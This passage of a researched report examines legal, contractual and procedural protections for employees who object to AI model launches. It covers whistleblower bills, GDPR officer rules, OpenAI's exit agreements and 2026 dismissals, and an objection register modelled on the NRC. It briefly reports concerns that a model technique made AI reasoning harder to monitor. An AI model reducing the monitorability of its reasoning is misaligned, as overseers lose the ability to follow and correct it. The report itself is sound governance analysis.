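The code's protection for objectors is weaker. Signatories promise a "healthy risk culture", and the code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk and not dismissing, demoting or otherwise retaliating against staff who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. The second example also concerns reporting. A dismissed employee can't sue for breach of the code, but a regulator might ask the company how her treatment fits with its promises.

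### The federal whistleblower bill

The United States still has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

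The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide, whether or not they had a safety role. They could report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The last category matters most for safety objections, because an employee wouldn't have to show that the danger itself was illegal.

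The bill before the U.S. Congress would protect "providing information" about these problems, among other acts. In congress.wiki's copy of the House version, the recipients include regulators, the attorney general and members of Congress, and the bill also protects people who start or assist official investigations. Someone who only declined to sign would have to argue that her refusal itself provided information, so she would be wise to send the memo under this bill too.

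AIWI wants the bill to let courts issue injunctions when there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. It also wants the bill to protect employees who go public when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Under its proposal, employers could no longer use confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports. These changes would bring the bill closer to the EU's directive, but an employee would still be protected only once she had reported something.

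### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The government could block a dangerous model only by asking a federal court in Washington, D.C. for an order.

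The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that this would undo most of the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. He also points to a clause apparently intended to take away states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. In the leaked text, that clause isn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so it would have no effect.

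Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft would let states keep their whistleblower laws, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that any override of state law should be narrow and come with a federal standard generally stronger and broader than states can provide. The company planned to clarify in the draft that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

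Under his answer, employees could still lose protection, because California could keep its rule against retaliation but lose some of the duties whose breach they can report. For example, if the bill overrode the requirement to publish and follow a safety framework, an employee could no longer rely on SB 53 to show that a company broke state law by breaking its own promise. She might still be protected if she reported a breach of the new federal duties, because section 1102.5 covers federal law too. Whether she lost protection would therefore depend on how closely the federal duties matched California's, and especially on whether a company still had to follow its own framework.

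Critics were more concerned with the power to stop a model. Wiblin objected that one department and one court would decide whether to halt dangerous research, and that states could not step in. In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. An Anthropic spokesperson stressed that the company's bill would let the government block dangerous deployments. Wiblin reports that Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but blamed its communication.

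The FRONTIER Act would also replace state frontier AI laws with federal ones, according to one sponsor's office. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains that the bill grew out of a larger June draft that included whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill's sponsors hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible House vote in December. An employee deciding whether to object in December 2026 still has to rely on state law.

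### Data protection officers

European privacy law instead protects a particular office. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), public bodies and many companies that handle personal data on a large scale must appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation on the law, checks whether it complies and deals with the regulator. Some senior council officers in England also have special protection against dismissal, but the data protection officer is a closer comparison for AI developers because many private companies must have one.

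Article 38 of the GDPR forbids an organisation from telling its data protection officer how to carry out the officer's tasks, and from dismissing or penalising the officer for performing them. The officer must report directly to the highest level of management. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The officer is protected for giving advice, even without having reported a breach or refused to do something illegal. In guidelines adopted in 2017, European regulators give the example of an officer who thinks a project is risky and advises the company to carry out a formal assessment. The company can't dismiss the officer for that advice, even if it disagrees and turns out to be right.

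But the data protection officer has no veto. The company can reject the officer's advice, and the guidelines only recommend that it record its reasons. If Anthropic's RSO had the same legal protection, Anthropic couldn't dismiss the RSO for refusing to approve a Risk Report, because deciding whether to approve it is part of the job. That would make the RSO's sign-off authority much stronger than the data protection officer's right to advise.

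The EU Court of Justice has read Article 38 as protecting the officer's independence rather than their employment in general. In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company dismissed its data protection officer, who also ran its legal department, saying it was outsourcing both kinds of work. Article 38 forbids dismissing officers for performing their tasks, which wasn't the reason the company gave. German law goes further and requires a serious reason for dismissal, whether or not that reason relates to data protection. The court held that member states may add this protection as long as it doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims. For example, a country can't force a company to keep an officer who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the job properly.

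The court took the same view in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), in which a company had removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. It added that a data protection officer can't hold another position that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because having to check their own decisions would be a conflict of interest.

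The facts of *Leistritz* suggest how a developer might get around a rule like Article 38 if a country adopted one for AI safety officers. The company could reorganise its safety work and abolish the post of an officer who kept refusing to sign. The officer would then have to prove that the reorganisation was a pretext. A rule like Germany's would make that tactic harder, because the company would need a serious reason to dismiss the officer at all.

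## Protection by contract and company policy

A contract can protect an employee where the law doesn't. For example, the head of biology testing could have a contract that forbids the company from dismissing her for refusing to sign off, even if she gives no reason. Few people at AI developers can negotiate a clause like that, so most depend on promises that their employer has published and can usually change.

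### Terms a safety officer could ask for

Senior executives at US companies often agree in advance what will happen if the company dismisses them. A safety officer could ask for similar terms, adapted to the job:

1. Dismissal only for stated causes. The contract would list them, for example fraud or persistent neglect of the job, and state that refusing to approve a model isn't one. It should also treat abolishing the post as a dismissal.
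2. Notice to the board. The company would have to tell the directors some weeks before removing the officer, who could then put their case. At OpenAI, the obvious people to hear it would be the members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).
3. Vesting on dismissal. Technology companies pay many of their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. An officer whose $8 million of shares vested evenly over four years would lose $6 million if the company dismissed her after one. The contract could let her keep those shares unless she had given one of the listed causes.
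4. Legal costs. The company would pay for a lawyer of the officer's choice, even in a dispute with the company itself. Companies commonly cover officers' costs when somebody else sues them over their work, which wouldn't help here.
5. A right to speak to named outsiders. The contract would name them, perhaps a regulator and an outside evaluator, and set out what each may hear and through which channel.

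These terms make removing an officer expensive but not impossible. Courts rarely force a company to keep employing someone, and a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford the payout. The notice clause may therefore matter more than the money, because the directors would hear about the dispute before a replacement approved the release. Vesting removes the officer's fear of losing the shares, but the officer still gains if a launch raises the share price. A fixed cash payment would avoid that incentive.

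Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't give the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) any of the first four terms. The RSO and safety executives at other companies could still have them in private contracts, which companies rarely publish.

Anthropic has offered its staff generally something close to the fifth term. In October 2026 it announced that staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would have "employee-like access" to its systems. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic said employees should share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures (the models' internal designs). This is a permission from the company, which could presumably narrow it. OpenAI also lets its outside assessors talk to the researchers responsible for the work under review,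 but thezvi notes that it limits whom they can talk to.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

The best-known contract terms at an AI developer in 2024 worked against objectors. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements barring them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who later described the failures of the Deployment Safety Board, refused to sign although he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth.

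Severance agreements ordinarily offer a departing employee extra money in return for silence, and the employee can decline. OpenAI's exit documents instead put at risk compensation the employee had already earned.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. In August, according to the financial site CapEdge, Altman said that the company had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity.

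Whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the federal whistleblower bill, wrote to OpenAI about the matter. His letter also cited a report that the company had rushed safety testing of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

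In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay
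- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff criticise the company publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI met much of the first principle when it withdrew its exit terms. The fourth is much harder for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide when internal channels have failed and a secret should be made public.

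### Who can enforce a promise in a policy

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its RSO, acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, job candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Its agreements may still include a non-disparagement clause, but the clause can't stop signatories from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Being able to disclose the clause matters because a secret restriction is much harder to challenge, as OpenAI's former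 employees found.

The promise covers criticism but not the disclosure of confidential information. A former employee could write that she thinks Claude is unsafe, but the policy wouldn't entitle her to publish the confidential test results that convinced her.

She might not need anyone to enforce this promise. If she never signed a non-disparagement clause, Anthropic has no such clause to enforce and can't add one later without her consent. If she did sign one and Anthropic sued her for raising a safety concern, she could cite its public promise in her defence.

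Anthropic's separate promise to protect people from retaliation for reporting noncompliance is harder to use, because a dismissed employee would have to bring the claim herself. California courts sometimes treat a company's written policies as part of the employment contract. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the state's supreme court accepted that such policies can limit an employer's power to dismiss, but said that a signed at-will agreement normally prevails. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), it let a company withdraw a job-security policy after reasonable notice. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and its board can change it. An employee whose report is protected by a whistleblower law would probably do better to sue under that law.

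California's attorney general may also be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company addresses its duties under SB 53 in a separate document.

The remaining means of enforcement are the board, which can insist that managers keep the company's promises, and public embarrassment. Embarrassment worked quickly in 2024, when OpenAI abandoned its exit terms within days of the Vox report, without a lawsuit. It is much less effective when the company says that an employee broke the rules and that it can't explain how.

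### The leak investigation at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had been outspoken. Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad that he was allowed to say so (thezvi quotes both posts). Wang had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and coined the term "pacing".

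Korbak and Balesni were especially concerned about monitorability, which is how well people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. During the summer, Balesni helped write a proposal that companies agree not to develop designs that hide this reasoning. Hindustan Times reports that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

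Greenblatt was also helping METR investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. Korbak had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

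On 1 September The Information published an article claiming that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Within weeks OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 pm, and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

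### What each researcher was told

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had lost its trust because of how he communicated with METR. In his post, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, he says nobody told him what he had said or done wrong, or when, and that nobody put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

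Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Both men also say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages.

Wang says the reason she heard for her dismissal was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access to help with recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before she was dismissed, but it never did, and messages for the executive kept arriving among her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. Either Wang misunderstood the reason, or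 OpenAI objected to something else that it hasn't made public.

A week after the dismissals, the researchers published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of the article in The Information, which they said had undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They said that OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work itself, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time. They also said that Balesni had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

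They asked OpenAI to go ahead with embedding outside auditors, to stop developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to keep allowing open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, but they did not ask for their jobs back. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with those groups. They wrote that colleagues could no longer tell what was allowed if conduct that was normal in September could get someone dismissed in October.

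### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that there had been a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They said OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* also reports. They declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

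*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each of the three dismissed employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

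OpenAI also told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would cut METR off, but METR was among the assessors it signed up in November. All three researchers have nevertheless criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

### What neither side has shown

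OpenAI says the researchers mishandled information, but it has not said what the information was, who received it or which rule they broke. It could probably publish the rule without revealing anything about its models. That would help settle an important disagreement, since OpenAI calls its policies clear and the researchers say some were still being written.

The researchers haven't published their messages or the permissions they say they had. Balesni's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt may not have covered everything he sent or the app he used to send it. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages to show whether there was a leak.

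In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that the explanations looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time. The argument is somewhat persuasive, especially since OpenAI later referred to a bigger breach that it wouldn't describe. But an investigation that starts with one leak can turn up different violations by different people, and a company might well dismiss them together to stop them from warning one another. Before the dismissals, OpenAI had also tolerated very blunt public criticism from at least two of the three.

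On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why sharing it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

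The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. If the report is right, employees could raise concerns at OpenAI, but executives gave those concerns less weight than the launch schedule.

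No lawsuit, settlement or reply to the lawmakers appears to have become public by early December 2026. The researchers may have complained to a state agency without announcing it.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, after checking it for sensitive information. He had also sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and he later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had given the memo as a major reason for dismissing him instead of just warning him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Aschenbrenner at least knew which document OpenAI objected to, so he could describe it and argue that sharing it was normal, whereas Korbak,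 Wang and Balesni can only defend themselves against the accusations they know about.

### When a breach of confidentiality is the stated reason

If an employee claims she was fired in retaliation for a protected report, even an at-will employer needs to show another reason, and a breach of confidentiality is a very strong one. Safety researchers are unusually exposed to this accusation because they handle secret information, often discuss their work with outsiders, and may have to do so before anyone has settled the rules. A company that wanted to get rid of a critic could search her messages until it found a violation, but a company investigating a real leak would run much the same search and might issue much the same statement. Neither could describe the violation in detail without spreading the secret further.

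An investigator could learn a lot from how OpenAI treated people who broke the same rules but hadn't criticised the company. Korbak says disappearing messages are basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If OpenAI executives also used them for work and kept their jobs, the Signal chats would look like an excuse. The company's account would be much more convincing if it had dismissed other people for similar conduct. Most of this evidence is available only to OpenAI.

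SB 53 wouldn't have protected the researchers' conversations with METR, because it doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients. It might have protected their warnings to managers, but OpenAI could defend itself against a claim based on those warnings by citing the conversations with METR. A contractual right to speak to named outsiders would help if it specified the channel and the information covered. An officer who used the agreed channel could rebut an accusation that she bypassed the rules, and a company would have a much clearer case against one who didn't.

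Developers have good reasons to protect their secrets. A rival that learned the design of a new model could save months of work, and a thief who obtained its weights could run it without any of the developer's safeguards. The Free Press Journal reports that, a few weeks before the Signal chats story came out, police arrested a man accused of bugging confidential discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms. Anthropic does not let its staff tell METR about model architectures because it thinks that information is especially likely to leak.

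Keeping designs secret can also serve safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the article about Astra by warning of a race to build models that nobody can monitor. The dismissed researchers were trying to prevent the same race. If one of them had leaked the design, the leak could have encouraged other companies to copy it. Deleting messages also makes it harder for a company to trace a leak, even if it is a sensible protection against hackers.

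A company can let someone independent check why it dismissed a safety researcher without making confidential information public. A contract could require managers to give their reasons in writing and show the evidence to a director outside management before the dismissal takes effect. Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already receive confidential information about the company's models, so showing them the evidence would add little risk of a leak. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee members saw the evidence.

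## Recording objections so that outsiders can check them

Even if a committee member had looked at the evidence against Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the public would still have to take that member's word for what it showed. Outsiders have the same problem with objections to a launch. A dated record of each objection would help, although it can prove some claims much more easily than others.

### Four claims

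An outsider might want to check four things:

1. Someone objected.
2. The objection reached the person who made the decision.
3. That person answered it.
4. The company left no other objection out.

A dated memo can show that someone objected, and a signed reply from the chief executive would show that he received the objection and answered it. But no single document can show that the record is complete, because a complete record would have to include every objection anyone at the company raised.

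System cards and Risk Reports currently support very little of this:

| Claim | What would prove it | What developers publish now |
|---|---|---|
| Someone objected | A dated copy of the objection | Very rarely anything; Anthropic's review of its 2025 sabotage report is an exception |
| It reached the decider | The decider's dated acknowledgement | Anthropic's rule that feedback on a Risk Report goes to the executives who approve it, but no proof for a particular comment |
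| The decider answered | A dated reply with reasons | No regular record of replies |
| Nothing is missing | A full count that someone independent can test | Nothing |

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gives the final, unredacted version of a Risk Report to at least 200 employees. The public version must disclose each redaction, usually with a brief reason. Any of those employees could compare the two versions and notice if the company had cut an important risk from the public one. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to show them the internal feedback, so they may not know that a colleague criticised the report.

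### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026, former OpenAI employee David Robinson said publicly that the company wasn't being careful enough. He had worked there for three and a half years, most recently as a Safety Transparency Lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026). He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

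Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that this approach starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

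In an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, he said that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about its models while it continued to train and deploy them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). He didn't claim that the reports hid the danger, but readers could learn much about the risks from them without learning that the person in charge of the reports thought the company was taking too little care.

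Robinson doesn't appear to have accused executives of suppressing a particular objection, either. He may not have had a serious objection to most of the 12 launches. He told NPR that OpenAI's approach had worked well for chatbots, and that models which act in the world need far more rigour than was necessary "even a few months ago" (transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he had also hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his alone. The firm's involvement is a reason to read his account with some care, but it doesn't change what his job allowed him to see.

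Tom's Hardware reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but thought the company's pace made this next to impossible. Even a good record of objections would not include the concerns of someone who decides that objecting is hopeless and leaves.

### How much silence proves

Developers hardly ever publish an objection alongside a launch. The absence of a published objection should reassure outsiders only to the extent that the company would be likely to publish one if it existed.

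Let p be the chance that a launch drew at least one serious objection, and r the chance that the company would publish it. If the company has published nothing, the chance that there was a serious objection is:

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + 1 − p]

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 launches drew a serious objection, so p is 0.3. If r is 0.1, the company publishes 30 of the objections and withholds 270. Adding the 700 launches that drew no objection leaves 970 with no published objection, and 28% of those had a hidden one. Seeing no published objection therefore barely changes an outsider's initial estimate of 30%.

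If r is 0.9, the company hides only 30 objections. There are then 730 silent launches, of which about 4% had a hidden objection, so silence is quite good evidence that nobody seriously objected.

When r is low, outsiders learn little from a long run of launches with no published objections. With the same p, a company would publish no objections in 12 launches about 69% of the time if r were 0.1, and about 2% of the time if r were 0.9.

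These numbers are made up. The calculation assumes that companies don't invent serious objections, and that every serious objection is equally likely to become public. The second assumption is probably too optimistic, because a company has more reason to hide an objection that would damage it badly. The 12-launch figures also treat each launch as independent, although one secretive chief executive could affect them all. A launch without objections can still be dangerous, because the staff may all have missed the same problem.

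Outsiders don't know what share of serious internal objections (r) any developer publishes. Anthropic's publication of its internal review in 2025 suggests that it publishes some, at least when the stakes are low. A company could announce that it publishes nearly all of them, but outsiders would need a way to check this.

### How an objection register would work

A developer can keep an objection register, a dated record of objections, the replies to them and the decisions that followed. Suppose the head of biology testing from the earlier example works at a company with a register. She thinks the tests missed a serious risk and wants to stop the release.

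1. She files a written objection that names the decision, explains what is wrong with the evidence and sets out what she wants done. The register accepts any written objection to a training run, internal use or a release, so her manager can't keep it out by calling it "feedback".
2. The system gives her entry the next number in a single sequence and records the time. Nobody can overwrite it. Corrections and replies become new entries linked to the old one.
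3. She immediately gets a receipt with the entry's number, the time and a cryptographic fingerprint of the text. The company signs the receipt digitally, so it can't easily deny having issued it.
4. The chief executive confirms that he has read the objection before he decides, and replies in writing with his reasons. The system records when he did each of these things.
5. At the end of every day, the company sends a fingerprint of the whole register to a third party, such as a regulator or an accounting firm, which stores it with the date.

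A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good modern method, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint or to recover the text from its fingerprint. The third party can therefore store the fingerprint without learning what the objection was about. Someone could still guess a very short entry and test the guess, so the system should add random characters to the entry before calculating the fingerprint.

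Suppose a year later the company shows an inspector an entry in which she merely asked for clearer charts. The inspector recalculates the register's fingerprint and compares it with the one the third party stored on the day she filed. If they differ, someone has changed the register since then. The company can't hide the change by altering its own copy of the fingerprint, because it doesn't control the third party's copy.

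The fingerprint doesn't show that the register is complete, because it covers only what the company entered. If her manager had persuaded her to raise the matter over lunch instead, the register would not mention it, and every fingerprint would still match. The company could also delete her entry on the afternoon she filed it, before the daily fingerprint went out, and give its number to someone else. She would then need her receipt to prove that the entry had existed.

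### Checking receipts against the register

An inspector can check for missing entries by picking receipts at random and looking for the matching entries in the register. The inspector might be an internal auditor or an outside assessor, as long as the managers who run the register don't choose which receipts to check.

If the company had left out 10% of the objections for which it issued receipts, each randomly chosen receipt would have a 90% chance of matching an entry. The chance that 20 receipts would all match is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the check would reveal an omission about 88% of the time. This illustration assumes a large number of receipts, a truly random choice and objectors who are willing to show theirs.

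The check is much weaker when only a small share of the objections is missing. If the company had left out 1% of them, an inspector checking 20 receipts would discover the omission only about 18% of the time, and would need roughly 300 receipts for a 95% chance. If the company had removed one entry out of 100, checking 20 receipts would reveal the removal 20% of the time.

So an inspector would probably catch a company that routinely loses objections, but could easily miss the one objection the company most wanted to hide. To expose that, the objector would have to come forward with her receipt. The receipt should contain only a number, a time and a fingerprint, and none of the objection's text, because an engineer who keeps a confidential memo at home gives her employer a reason to dismiss her. She can still use the receipt to prove that she filed something without revealing what it was.

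An inspector can't rely on the company for a list of receipts, since the company could leave out the awkward ones. An outside reporting service could issue the receipts and keep its own list, which would also let anonymous objectors take part. Objections that staff made in meetings or on Slack would still have no receipts. To find those, the inspector could privately interview a random sample of people who worked on the launch and ask whether they had raised objections outside the service.

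The public would need to see only a small part of the register. With each launch, the company could publish the number of objections, how many the chief executive had answered before approving the release, and the register's latest fingerprint. If the company later reported a lower number, readers could compare the two.

### The US nuclear regulator's procedure

Robinson wants AI developers to learn from nuclear power and aviation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, already has a formal process for its staff to record technical disagreements. The process does much of what an objection register would do, though without cryptography.

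The NRC has separate procedures for disagreement before and after a decision. Non-concurrence is for positions still in draft, according to an NRC staff presentation. Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin' at the NRC*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes it as open to staff whose job is to review the draft, so it resembles the head of biology testing withholding her approval and giving a reason. A differing professional opinion (DPO) challenges a position the agency has already established.

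The NRC (2023) sets out the DPO procedure in a directive that applies to employees and contractors. The NRC expects them to discuss the disagreement with their supervisors first. If that doesn't settle it, they can file a form, and a manager outside the dispute coordinates the case. A panel of employees who know the subject reviews the objection and reports to a senior official, who must give the objector a decision with reasons. The objector chooses one panel member, according to the NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-005*. Any changes the official orders are given completion dates, and the objector must be told about delays.

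The objector can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The official who made the first decision must then state in writing their views on the disputed points. Someone who doesn't want to deal with the decision-maker directly can have a manager act as a surrogate. An objector who files a DPO can still go to the agency's inspector general or to Congress.

One example of such a record is case DPO-2008-001, which concerned how the NRC was closing Generic Safety Issue 191, the danger that debris from a broken pipe could clog a reactor's emergency cooling system. The NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010) lists a nine-page objection dated 6 October 2008, an email sent the same day to notify the agency's top manager, and another email telling the objector that the agency had accepted the case. The NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010) adds memos from June and July 2009 and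 a statement of views on the appeal.

These documents are good evidence that someone objected, that senior managers knew and that the agency dealt with the objection. The public got the first set in April 2010, 18 months after the filing, through a Freedom of Information Act request. No equivalent law lets an outsider request OpenAI's internal records.

Case numbers also help outsiders notice missing records. DPO-2017-005, for example, was about recordkeeping in one of the NRC's regional offices. If the agency numbers its cases in order, it had at least four others in 2017, and an outsider who can't find one of them can ask for it. The directive lets the agency decide whether to release DPO records, so it may refuse.

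Legislators can also ask for a whole category of records by name. In September 2026, when the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook, legislators asked it for non-concurrences its staff had filed, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The House Democrats who wrote to Altman a month later had no such records to request, so they had to ask him what had happened.

### Evaluations of the procedure

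The NRC has reviewed the DPO procedure many times. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* audited an earlier version in 2000. A special NRC panel then interviewed senior managers and went through the case files since 1994, which it could do only because the agency had kept them. Harrison's *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018) reviewed both the DPO and non-concurrence procedures to find improvements.

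In 2023 the NRC added a faster route for some cases, changed its time limits and referred staff to a new policy on retaliation. It was responding partly to a 2018 study of reprisals and of whether staff were afraid to raise concerns. This suggests that objectors had found the process slow and that some had worried about their careers, even though the agency had long encouraged them to speak up.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an outside group that promotes advanced reactors, also argued that the agency must hear differing views without letting them consume disproportionate resources. However, DPOs seem to be rare. The scale on the NRC's chart of yearly filings stops at ten, while the NRC (2014) said that it makes "hundreds if not thousands of decisions each year". The total work may therefore be modest even if each case takes a lot of it. As with companies' internal channels, a low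 number of filings alone doesn't show that staff are content.

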